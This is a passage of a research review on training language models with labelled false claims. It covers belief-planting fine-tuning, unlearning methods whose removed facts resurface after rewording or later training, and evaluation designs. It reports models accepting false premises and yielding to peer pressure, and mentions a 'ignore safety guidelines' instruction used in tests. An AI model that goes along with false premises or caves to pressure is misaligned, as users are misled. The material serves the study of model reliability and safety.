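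The researchers tested whether the belief survived push-back by asking the model whether a claim was accurate, telling it that reliable sources disagreed, and then telling it to correct itself. The trained model still asserted the false claim after both rebuttals in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Extra training that penalised any mention of the tag raised this to 55%. In the main comparison, models trained on thousands of documents about one claim kept asserting it more often, even though their prompts contained no tag to cue it. Push-back most easily ended belief in blatantly false claims and in invented events after the model's knowledge cutoff.

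A developer would care more about what happens when the tag is absent. After training on tagged documents alone, the model's score for leaked belief was 0.56 even at the lowest learning rate, and 0.67 and 0.77 at higher ones. Sutradhar and Roger therefore added ordinary chats with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact, which together made up only 5.6% of the final training examples. The earlier finding that a low learning rate kept the belief from appearing without the tag probably depended on such chats. Together with the stratified inoculation results, this is fairly strong evidence that a label works only if the training text also shows the model what to do without it.

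Even then, some of the effect may extend to statements outside the tag. The researchers used a method that translates a model's internal activity into words, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong" among the ten most prominent. When a false statement appeared in the prompt without a tag, the average count was 1.74 in the original model and between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained models. Inside the tag, it was almost zero. The training therefore also weakened the internal signs of falsehood for statements outside the tag, though this doesn't mean the models would repeat those statements to a user.

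The tag did limit the damage to the model's judgement of other claims. The researchers asked models whether invented rivers, companies and minerals were real. The original model gave "real" an average probability of under 1%. This rose to 12% after training with the tag and to 34% after ordinary training on documents about a single false fact. If a developer has to train on false text, marking it may do more to protect the model's judgement of other claims than to protect the model from the marked claim.

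### From habits to facts

The experiments with source tags and the facts tag tested whether models absorbed particular claims. Those with inoculation prompts and the quarantine token tested for languages, writing styles and harmful behaviour. Dangerous medical advice partly fits both groups, because some of the bad answers used in training contained false statements about drugs. But the judges rated how dangerous the model's new answers were, and didn't check whether it repeated those statements.

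The leakage probably carries over from habits to facts, because both kinds of training change the same weights through the same loss. It could be worse for facts, because the question itself could act as a cue. Any question about the Ansel Bridge shares its subject, and probably several words, with every marked document about the bridge, whereas an ordinary request has little in common with an instruction to be malicious.

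The successes are less likely to carry over to false claims. The model that learned to answer in Spanish only when instructed could otherwise answer in English. A model that has read only one date for a bridge has no other date to give, so the unmarked text would have to supply 1954. A general instruction also can't make a thousand different myths predictable, as a short one can with thousands of Spanish answers. Each document's prompt would have to state that document's claim, as in the facts-tag training.

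The obvious words for marking a falsehood, such as "myth", "false" and "claim", raise another problem because people also use them when they want to check something. If training tied 1931 to those words, the date would be most likely to come up when a careful user asked about myths about the bridge. The model might well add that the date is wrong, since the training text did, but none of the experiments reported here tested this.

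## Training against a false claim and trying to remove it

Instead of labelling a false claim as false, a developer can train the model not to write it. The training can lower the claim's probability directly or teach the model to prefer the correction. Neither method rewards the model for producing the claim, so both avoid the main worry from the first section. But lowering the false claim's probability doesn't always make the true one more likely, and a model that has stopped stating a false claim can start again after further training on harmless text.

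### Two objectives

*Unlearning* is training meant to remove particular knowledge or behaviour from a model. The simplest kind, *gradient ascent*, runs ordinary fine-tuning in reverse. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, give the quantity that it tries to make as small as possible:

objective = average of log π(y | x) over all pairs (x, y) in D

D is a set of prompts x with unwanted answers y, and π(y | x) is the probability the model currently gives to y after x. Ordinary fine-tuning would minimise the same average with a minus sign in front. The formula doesn't specify what the model should answer instead. It also has no lowest value, because the logarithm of a probability can fall without limit, so prolonged training can ruin a model. After gradient ascent, a small Llama model answered Li and colleagues' question about an author's parents by repeating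 the word "always".

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) does specify a better answer. Each training example has a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis, gives the loss in this form:

loss = − average of log σ( β × [ log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)) ] )

π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The function σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a positive number that the developer chooses to scale the comparison. For the Ansel Bridge, x would be the question about its opening, y⁺ would be 1954 and y⁻ would be 1931.

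The loss depends only on how much the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's has grown since training began. If training cuts the probability of the preferred answer, 1954, from 20% to 10% and that of the rejected answer, 1931, from 5% to 0.5%, then with β = 1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.18, even though the model is now half as likely to give the right answer.

### Where the probability goes

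Ren calls the main side effect of pushing an answer down the *squeezing effect*. A model computes a score for each possible answer (strictly, for each next token). The *softmax* function then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1. In Ren's simplified model, where only the last layer trains, one step of gradient ascent changes the scores as follows:

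- the unwanted answer's score falls by s × (1 − p), where p is its current probability
- every other answer's score rises by s × its own current probability

Here s is the size of the step. The likeliest answer therefore gets the largest boost, whether or not it is right.

Suppose that the model wrongly favours 1960 for the bridge, perhaps because a better-known bridge nearby opened that year. The table shows one step with s = 1. (The starting probabilities are invented.)

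| Answer | Before | After pushing 1931 down | After pushing 1931 down and 1954 up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 (wrong) | 70% | 81.7% | 53.4% |
| 1954 (right) | 20% | 14.2% | 41.4% |
| 1931 (the myth) | 5% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| 1945 (wrong) | 5% | 3.0% | 3.8% |

Training against the myth almost eliminates 1931, but 1960 gains 11.7 points, half of them from the right answer, 1954. Before the softmax divides by the total, the step multiplies the share of 1960 by 2.01 and that of 1954 by 1.22. The total grows by a factor of 1.73, so only 1960 ends up with a larger share. A second step would leave 1954 at 8% and 1960 at 90%.

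The result depends on how likely the myth was before training. If the model had started at 70% for 1931 and 5% for 1960, the same step would have *raised* 1954 from 20% to 28%. Ren proves that the unwanted answer always loses probability and that the likeliest of the other answers always gains. The rest tend to lose most when the unwanted answer was already improbable. Gradient ascent may therefore help with a myth the model was already likely to state, and do harm with one it would hardly ever have stated.

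The last column adds an equal push up on 1954, which is roughly what DPO does. The boosts to the other answers cancel out, and the right answer doubles its share. But the boosts cancel only where both answers follow exactly the same words, as "The bridge opened in 1954" and "The bridge opened in 1931" do at the year. Longer answers soon diverge, and after that nothing offsets the squeeze. Ren checked this with a toy model with a 16-token vocabulary. Pushing tokens up without pushing any down flattened its predictions, while equal numbers of pushes up and down concentrated them on a few tokens.

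The same thing happens in real language models, at least in the small ones Ren tested (up to about 3 billion parameters). After long DPO training on general chat data, both the preferred and the rejected answers became less likely. To find out where the probability had gone, Ren built a sequence from the model's most likely token at each position. This sequence, which need not be a sensible sentence, kept gaining probability while the other answers lost it. Ren attributes this to the combined effect of all the other rejected answers in the dataset. Each has only a slight squeezing effect, but there are thousands of them, and the effect gets stronger as training makes them less likely.

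### Answers that were never targets

Ordinary fine-tuning directly raises only the probability of the target answers, but it also affects other answers. Ren fine-tuned models on 5,000 prompts with their preferred answers and tracked the probability of various other answers for 500 of those prompts. Rephrasings of the target became more likely early in training and less likely later, while ungrammatical strings became less likely from the start. Training on the target also raises the probability of similar text at first, but as the target takes up more of the probability, less remains for everything else.

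By contrast, the probability of answering one training question with the answer to another kept rising throughout training, though more slowly than the probability of the right answer. Ren suggests that this could explain one kind of hallucination, where a model reuses a phrase that was correct in another context, and expects the problem to be worse when the two questions are similar.

Labelled falsehoods could create this situation. Suppose one training example asks what wrong opening date the guidebooks give for a bridge, with the answer 1931, and another asks when the bridge opened, with the answer 1954. Both answers are correct, but training on the first question might also make the model more likely to answer 1931 to the second. This is only a prediction, because Ren measured chat responses rather than dates.

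### Reducing the squeeze

Ren's remedy is to fine-tune on both the preferred and the rejected answers before starting DPO. The rejected answers are then fairly likely when DPO begins to lower their probability, so the squeeze is weaker. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's responses to those of a normally trained one 69% of the time, and Claude did so 60% of the time. The remedy is awkward for false claims because it starts by training the model to state them. Ren warns of a similar risk with sensitive or inappropriate text, and suggests first fine-tuning on a variety of acceptable answers instead.

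Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, offer a more detailed account of the cause. They look at the error, meaning the difference between the model's probabilities and the training label, and split it into separate directions. In the simplified model, each training step multiplies the error in a given direction by roughly

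1 − η × λ

where η is the learning rate (scaled by the size of the model's internal features) and λ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. In normal training η is positive, so errors shrink. Pushing an answer down amounts to making η negative, so errors grow, and they grow fastest where the curvature is greatest. If λ stayed constant, 50 steps with η = −0.1 would multiply an error by about 11 where λ is 0.5, but only by 1.6 where it is 0.1.

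Their remedy calculates each update from slightly shifted weights, which counteracts this growth if the shift has the right sign. Shifting only the output layer adds almost no computation. In GPT-2 and in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, this made the preferred answers more likely than plain DPO did and stopped the most likely answer from gaining probability. But the probability of the rejected answers fell more slowly, so a developer using it against a myth might need to train for longer.

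A simpler approach is to stop training against an answer once the model is already unlikely to give it. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the rejected answer's part of the DPO loss by a weight that approaches 0 as the model's probability for that answer falls. On a general benchmark, a 72-billion-parameter model that describes images scored 89.6 with the paper's full method, which also changes the fine-tuning before DPO. It scored 84.9 with plain DPO, the same as with no fine-tuning. If a model hardly ever stated a myth, this weight would nearly switch off the training against it, which is close to leaving the myth out of the training.

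### Removed facts that survive in other words

Squeezing causes a different problem when the model has already learned the unwanted claim. The most likely alternatives to a sentence are often paraphrases of it, so lowering the sentence's probability can make them more likely.

Li and colleagues found that a model trained to forget a sentence can still state the same fact in other words. They used TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors, in which researchers fine-tune a model on the invented facts and then try to make it forget some of them. When asked what language one author writes in, the model originally answered that she "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". Li and colleagues then applied *negative preference optimization* (NPO), a form of gradient ascent that eases off on answers it has already made much less likely. The probability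 of the original sentence fell from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model now answered "She mainly writes in English." A test that looked only for the original wording would have counted this fact as forgotten.

*ReLearn* (2025) describes the same process as a seesaw. Training that lowers the probability of the most likely token at first raises the probability of the second most likely, which may reveal the same information. If the training continues, it lowers the second token's probability too, and the probability spreads over random tokens.

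Li and colleagues' solution is to lower the probability of the model's own most confident answers along with that of the original sentence. The table shows a score that combines forgetting with general ability, for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The last row is for a model that was never trained on the facts.

| Method | Forgetting 1% of the facts | Forgetting 10% |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.44 | 0.63 |
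| Also pushing down confident answers | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Never trained on those facts | 0.62 | 0.65 |

For the larger set, both methods come close to the model that never saw the facts, but neither does for the smaller set, which is more like removing a few myths.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which unlearned models revealed removed information when someone rephrased a question or translated it into another language.

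### Removed facts that come back

In their own experiments, Yoon and colleagues found that removed facts can return after fine-tuning on text that doesn't contain them. They took a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned the TOFU facts and made it forget 10 of the 200 authors, until it no longer gave their names when asked. They then fine-tuned it on one of two harmless sets of questions. One set was about the forgotten authors but never asked for their names. The other asked for names in the same wording as before, but only the names of authors the model was meant to remember.

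Training on similarly worded questions about other people brought back far more of the forgotten names than training on other facts about the forgotten authors. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, a few steps of training on the questions recovered some of the names, while training on the other facts recovered none. With another unlearning method, the questions restored all the names.

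*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that tests of this kind can put information into a model, and that their results depend on the format of the data. To check whether the extra training had supplied the answers, Yoon and colleagues gave the same training to a model that had never trained on the ten authors. It produced none of the authors' names in any of five checks, so the names must have survived in the unlearned model. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that models quickly relearn removed facts when trained on them again, but this is weaker evidence that the facts had survived, because the training supplies the answers.

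Yoon and colleagues explain the return by looking at which tokens the unlearning had suppressed. The answers to the questions about names tended to repeat a stock phrase like "The full name of the author is". Gradient ascent lowered the probability of this phrase (the prefix, in the terms of the first section) much more than that of the name after it (the claim). Training on the names of other authors made the phrase likely again, and the forgotten names came back with it.

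If this is right, varying the wording should help, and it did. When the researchers paraphrased the questions in the forgotten set before unlearning, 50 steps were enough to keep the names from returning. Paraphrasing also did less damage to the facts the model was supposed to keep. Its answers about those facts scored 0.41 for overlap with the correct ones, compared with 0.10 after unlearning with the original wording. This is a further reason to vary the wording of refutations that would otherwise all begin "The claim that".

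Similar wording may not always be the cause. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark, found that unlearned facts return more readily when the new text overlaps with the removed subject. Yoon and colleagues repeated its tests with equal amounts of training for each kind of text, and most of that advantage disappeared. In a model that had unlearned facts about Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum" filler, which can't have taught the model anything about Harry Potter, brought back about as much as text about him did. Yoon and colleagues point out that the filler was as similar in form to the target questions as the other texts were. But their measure of similarity counts single-character edits, and all three texts scored between 0.177 and 0.189, so it hardly distinguishes them.

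*When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) cites two other papers that also found that fine-tuning on data without the forgotten answers restored them. Yoon and colleagues also found that training a model to refuse, including with DPO, was far more vulnerable to this than methods designed for unlearning. Training a model to prefer a correction over a false claim is closer to training it to refuse than to erasing the claim, so it may be vulnerable too. But they didn't test corrections, which may hold up better than refusals because they give the model something else to say.

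### Never training on the claim

The model that had never trained on the ten authors had no knowledge of them to recover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether this advantage holds at a much larger scale. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For some, they first filtered out documents related to dangerous biology. Their stricter filter, a list of suspect terms, removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of training. For comparison, they suppressed the same knowledge in a model already trained on unfiltered text, using *circuit breaking*, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes unwanted material.

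At first the two approaches worked about equally well, sharply reducing scores on questions about the filtered subject with little effect on general ability. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The suppressed knowledge quickly returned in the models with circuit breaking, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing subject for much longer when the researchers deliberately trained them on it, through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens.

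The filtered models still did well when the question came with a passage that contained the answer. They would presumably use a myth in the prompt the same way. A model that has never read about the 1931 date won't produce the date unprompted, but it may accept it from a user. It also has no refutation to draw on, because a filter that removes every document mentioning the myth removes the refutations too.

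O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false text. They had another model rewrite an existing collection of scientific texts on the dangerous subject to be false, and mixed the results into the last stage of training, hoping that wrong beliefs would protect the model better than ignorance. This was another case in which adding false text showed no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the false documents often *raised* the filtered models' scores on the real questions. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess multiple-choice answers, and that the false accounts were too inconsistent to instil any belief. The documents carried no labels or corrections, so this isn't a test of labelled falsehoods.

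### Hiding an old claim or teaching a new one

In the unlearning experiments, a model first learned something as fact, and researchers then tried to suppress it. Training on a labelled falsehood resembles this only when the model already knows the myth. The refutation then competes with what the model learned earlier, and later training on harmless text could weaken the refutation and bring the myth back. This may have been true of the models that Tian and Rizoiu corrected after false training, which still favoured the right capital, but by a smaller margin than models that never had the false training. But leaving the myth out of the fine-tuning data wouldn't remove it from a model that already knows it, so the exposure effect could still be zero or negative.

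The case for leaving a myth out is stronger when the myth is obscure, because a model that doesn't already know it can learn it only from the labelled text. A model trained on the correction alone would resemble the one that had never trained on the ten authors, with no false date to recover. Training on the myth and its label instead stores the date in the model's weights, and the only protection is that the model has also learned to reject it.

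It probably makes little difference to this argument whether the model learned a claim in its original training or during fine-tuning. Yoon and colleagues saw removed facts return in both cases, with facts about invented authors learned in fine-tuning and Harry Potter facts learned in the original training. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) likewise reports that its method suppressed both kinds of knowledge. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes that unlearning changes how often a model expresses a fact but may leave intact the part of its probability distribution that contains the fact, so later training can bring the fact back. Unlike the experiments, this theory covers only facts learned during fine-tuning, which would include a new myth labelled as false.

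A developer could test the idea by training one model on a new myth with its correction and another on the correction alone, then fine-tuning both on the opening dates of other bridges. If only the first model began to give the false date, 1931, the correction would have suppressed that date without removing it. None of the studies reported here made that comparison.

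## Testing under rewording, distraction and pressure

A developer who has trained a model on labelled falsehoods will want to know whether it picked any of them up. A direct question can miss a myth that the model relies on without stating, or states only when a user insists. A fuller test needs at least five kinds of prompt:

| Condition | Example prompt | Sign of the myth |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | "When did the Ansel Bridge open?" | 1931 |
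| Reworded question | "In what year did traffic first cross the Ansel Bridge?" | 1931 |
| Task that depends on the date | "Draft an email booking the town band for the Ansel Bridge's centenary." | A booking for 2031 |
| False premise in another request | "Write a 50-word caption for a photo of the Ansel Bridge's opening in 1931." | A caption that keeps 1931 |
| Sustained challenge | "Are you sure? My guidebook says 1931," with a new objection after each reply | A switch to 1931 |

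In the false-premise and sustained-challenge conditions, the user mentions the year 1931, so a model can repeat it without having learned it in training. The user doesn't give the year in the other three conditions, so a wrong answer there is much stronger evidence that the model learned the false claim.

### Other words and other tasks

Language models often change their answers when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning, according to several studies cited in *Hallucination-R1* (2026). Measurements of a model's internal activity can be just as sensitive to rewording. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) examined an "honesty direction" in the activity of models fine-tuned on wrong answers. It scored at least 0.9997 on questions in their original wording, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but paraphrasing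 the questions lowered the score to 0.52–0.59, even when only a few words were replaced.

The false facts that Slocum and colleagues planted were much less sensitive to wording. Their documents were all in English, but the trained models gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Surrounding a question with up to ten distracting clauses made no difference either, so the models had not just learned to respond to certain words. But each model had trained on 40,000 varied documents. Training on a few dozen refutations that all begin "The claim that" might affect a model's answers only when the prompt has similar wording, so a developer should test prompts worded like the training text as well as prompts worded very differently.

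Slocum and colleagues tested the trained models on practical tasks. For example, they asked the model trained on the 450°F baking temperature to write code for a smart oven and to estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. The models used what they had learned in most practical tasks, except when the facts were blatantly false.

Such prompts are hard to write without giving the answer away. One task about a trading program mentioned that traders seemed to place orders around certain percentage levels, which is close to the planted claim about Fibonacci ratios. The researchers told the judging model not to count answers that just followed the task's assumptions. A task can also fail as a test if the model can finish it without using the fact. The email to the band, for example, works only if the model has to name a year.

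### False premises in routine requests

In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen and colleagues gave eight models 300 requests that each contained a false premise, first on their own and then with routine details such as the user's job, the output format and a request for no extra commentary. When asked about the features of Tesla's Model S at its launch in 2008, DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that the car had reached customers in 2012. When the researchers added that the text was for a literature review, asked for formal prose in a particular format and told the model to keep to the outline, it described a 2008 debut.

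| Model | Corrected the plain request | Accepted the premise in at least one of up to ten routine versions | Accepted it in a single routine version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 89.6% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 84.0% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 82.9% | 58.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 81.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 31.0% | 4.0% |

Chen and colleagues' headline result, that routine requests suppress 19–90% of corrections, uses the measure in the third column. This measure covers only premises that the model corrected in the plain request, and it counts a premise if the model fails on it at least once in up to ten attempts. A model that accepts each premise 4% of the time, with independent attempts, would accept 34% of premises at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.96¹⁰), which is close to Claude's 31.0%. Repeated attempts are a good way to find weaknesses,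 but they overstate how often a user would encounter them.

Describing the user's background barely changed how often models accepted false premises, while a length limit raised acceptance by an average of 8.9 percentage points. Instructions about what to leave out had the largest effect. With only a 50-word limit, GPT-5.1 accepted 10.3% of the false premises. When also told to state the content as fact without caveats, it accepted 90.0%. When it was told to ignore safety guidelines and not to question the premise, acceptance fell to 38.0%, and the other three models in this comparison also accepted fewer premises. The most aggressive wording is therefore not the hardest test, perhaps because models have learned to refuse requests that look like attacks.

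Models may be especially likely to accept false dates. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, accepted 54% of false dates and timelines but only 28% of false attributions, such as crediting someone with another person's achievement.

The result also depends on how firmly a question assumes the claim. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tested questions at five levels of firmness. On false claims, the accuracy of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B fell from 72.7% at the weakest level to 15.5% at the strongest. Reasoning before answering helped, but at the medium reasoning setting accuracy still fell from 78.8% to 29.6%.

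Telling a model to look for errors is only a partial remedy. Chen and colleagues took 134 premises that Qwen3.5-9B had accepted in routine requests and added an instruction to check facts. It then corrected 20.5% of them. In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, the researchers added wrong equations to 400 maths questions and scored each model on the questions it could otherwise solve:

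| | No wrong equations | Wrong equations | Wrong equations and an instruction to correct them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.0% | 85.6% | 88.2% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 96.4% | 56.7% | 69.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.7% | 40.7% | 26.8% |

The instruction made the smallest model worse. It tried to correct far more equations, but nearly all of its corrections were wrong.

Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini worked better. The researchers used 1,054 examples in which the request contained an error and the answer's first step corrected it. The model's score on questions with wrong equations rose to about 95%, while its score on clean questions dropped by about 3 points. This is encouraging for training on errors with corrections, but the researchers, like Raza and colleagues, didn't test the model on the errors it had trained on.

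Models often go along with a false premise in a prompt, even when they give the correct fact if asked directly. A caption that keeps 1931 therefore doesn't show that the model got the date from fine-tuning. To show that, a developer has to compare the fine-tuned model with one that wasn't trained on the myth.

### Pressure in both directions

Pressure can draw out a falsehood that a model doesn't state when asked directly. It can also talk a model out of a falsehood it has absorbed. Slocum and colleagues tested whether pressure could do the second, in three ways:

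- **A warning in the system prompt.** They told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This made it only slightly less likely to give the false answer.
- **A critique.** They showed the model a text based on the false fact and asked what was wrong with it. The trained models usually missed the error unless the fact was blatantly false. Some did better when told that another model had written the text.
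- **A debate.** A second model challenged the first over four turns. The trained models mostly held on to the false fact and often defended it with details from their training documents. Models that had only read the false account in their prompt often backed down.

One model used an inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems but called the same law false when asked to critique a text about it. Neither a question nor a critique is therefore enough on its own to show whether a model treats a claim as true. Longer reasoning didn't help much either. When Qwen3-32B reasoned for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering, it changed its position partway through in no more than about 10% of cases.

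The debates may have been a weaker test than they sound. In the published debate with the model trained on a false account of the Kansas vote, the challenger argued that a 52–48 result was too narrow to trigger an immediate abortion ban, but didn't mention that voters had rejected the amendment. When the researchers supplied the true account as a web search result, the trained models gave far fewer false answers. But a search result containing the false account shifted the original model's answers about as strongly toward the false claim. The models were mostly following the evidence in the prompt, so a model that gives up a false claim under this kind of pressure may not have held it weakly.

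Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, measured how peer pressure moves models toward wrong answers and toward correct ones. Four open models answered multiple-choice questions, read the answers of six invented peers and then answered again. The models abandoned a correct answer 15.6% of the time when the peers disagreed with each other, and 62.9% of the time when all six gave the same wrong answer. When all six gave the correct answer, the rate at which models corrected a wrong answer rose by less, from 32.7% to 51.5%. This difference may be partly because the questions that models first got wrong were harder.

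The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Qwen2.5-7B switched from a right answer to a unanimous wrong one 95.5% of the time, and from a wrong answer to a unanimous right one 98.2% of the time. For Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 18.4% and 5.0%. Qwen's final answer under this kind of pressure is therefore almost no evidence of what it had learned.

A developer can control for this by pushing the same model towards three different years in separate conversations: 1931, 1954 and a year that never appeared in training, such as 1938. If the model accepts 1938 as readily as 1931, it is just compliant. If it accepts 1931 more readily, training on the myth has probably influenced its answer. The developer should also record the model's answer before the challenge begins, to check whether the pressure changed it or it was 1931 from the start.

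### Five kinds of training

To find out whether the labelled falsehood caused the wrong answers, a developer would train separate copies of the same model on different text and give them all the same tests:

| Arm | Training text |
|---|---|
| No training | None |
| Truth only | "The Ansel Bridge opened in 1954." |
| Correction without the claim | "Some guidebooks give the wrong year for the Ansel Bridge. It opened in 1954." |
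| Claim with correction | "The claim that the Ansel Bridge opened in 1931 is false. It opened in 1954." |
| Claim alone | "The Ansel Bridge opened in 1931." |

The exposure effect is the difference between training on the claim with its correction and training on the correction without the claim. Comparing the correction without the claim to training on only the truth shows whether mentioning an error has its own effect, for example by making the model less confident in every date it gives. The untrained model shows how often 1931 comes up as a guess.

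The claim-alone arm checks whether the training was strong enough. If its models hardly ever answer 1931, the training was too weak to teach any date, and a low rate for the labelled claim would not show that the label had an effect.

Invented claims suit this experiment because the model can't have learned them before fine-tuning. They also let the developer swap the two years in half of the training runs, making 1931 the true date and 1954 the myth, which cancels out any bias the model has toward either year. Well-known myths need a separate experiment. Each arm needs several runs with different random seeds, because O'Brien and colleagues found that the seed alone could change the results a lot.

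### How many answers are enough

Suppose that models assert the myth in 3% of answers after the correction without the claim, and in 8% after the claim with correction. The usual approximation for the number of independent answers needed in each arm is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.03 × 0.97 + 0.08 × 0.92] / (0.08 − 0.03)² ≈ 323

The value 1.96 sets the risk of finding a difference when none exists at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it does exist. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes a calculation of this kind. The bushfire experiment found almost exactly these rates for neutral text and corrected posts, but it had only 36 answers for each, about a ninth of the number needed to detect the difference.

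The 323 answers have to be independent, so a developer can't get them by asking about the Ansel Bridge 323 times. If the model has learned the myth about this bridge, many of the answers will be wrong together, and if it hasn't, nearly all will be right. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats related answers as a cluster, and explains that a cluster of perfectly correlated answers is worth a single observation. *GYROval* (2026) gives a formula for how much larger the sample must be:

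design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

Here m is the number of answers about each claim and ρ is the correlation between them, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With ten answers per claim, each arm needs:

| ρ | Design effect | Answers per arm | Different claims per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 323 | 33 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 905 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 1,777 | 178 |
| 1 | 10 | 3,230 | 323 |

However often the developer repeats a question about one claim, the answers never give more information than 1/ρ independent answers would. At ρ = 0.2, asking about the bridge 323 times gives about as much information as five independent answers. Adding new claims is therefore more useful than repeating questions. A small pilot can give a rough estimate of ρ. *GYROval* also cites a rule of thumb that the usual methods for clustered data need about 50 clusters, so the 33 claims in the top row would be too few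 in any case.

Using the same claims in every arm lets the developer compare the arms claim by claim, which removes some of the variation and may reduce the numbers in the table. But answers from one training run are also related to each other, because they share whatever was peculiar to that run. Solving that problem requires more runs rather than more claims.

Scoring errors can easily hide a difference of 5 points. Chen and colleagues told their judging model what was false in each request, but for 6.5% of answers it still disagreed with human annotators about whether the model had corrected the premise. People should therefore read every answer that a judging model marks as asserting the myth, plus a sample of the rest. Refusals should stay in the total. When Slocum and colleagues asked about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the original model declined to answer about half the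 time and the trained models about a fifth of the time, but the published scores cover only the questions each model answered.

Five arms make ten pairs, and testing each pair under five conditions makes 50 comparisons. If each comparison has a 5% risk of a false alarm, two or three would look significant even if the training had no effect. Dividing the 5% by 50 prevents this, but it raises the number of independent answers needed per arm from 323 to about 700. Choosing one main comparison in advance requires fewer answers. For example, it could compare the claim with correction against the correction without the claim, on tasks that depend on the date.
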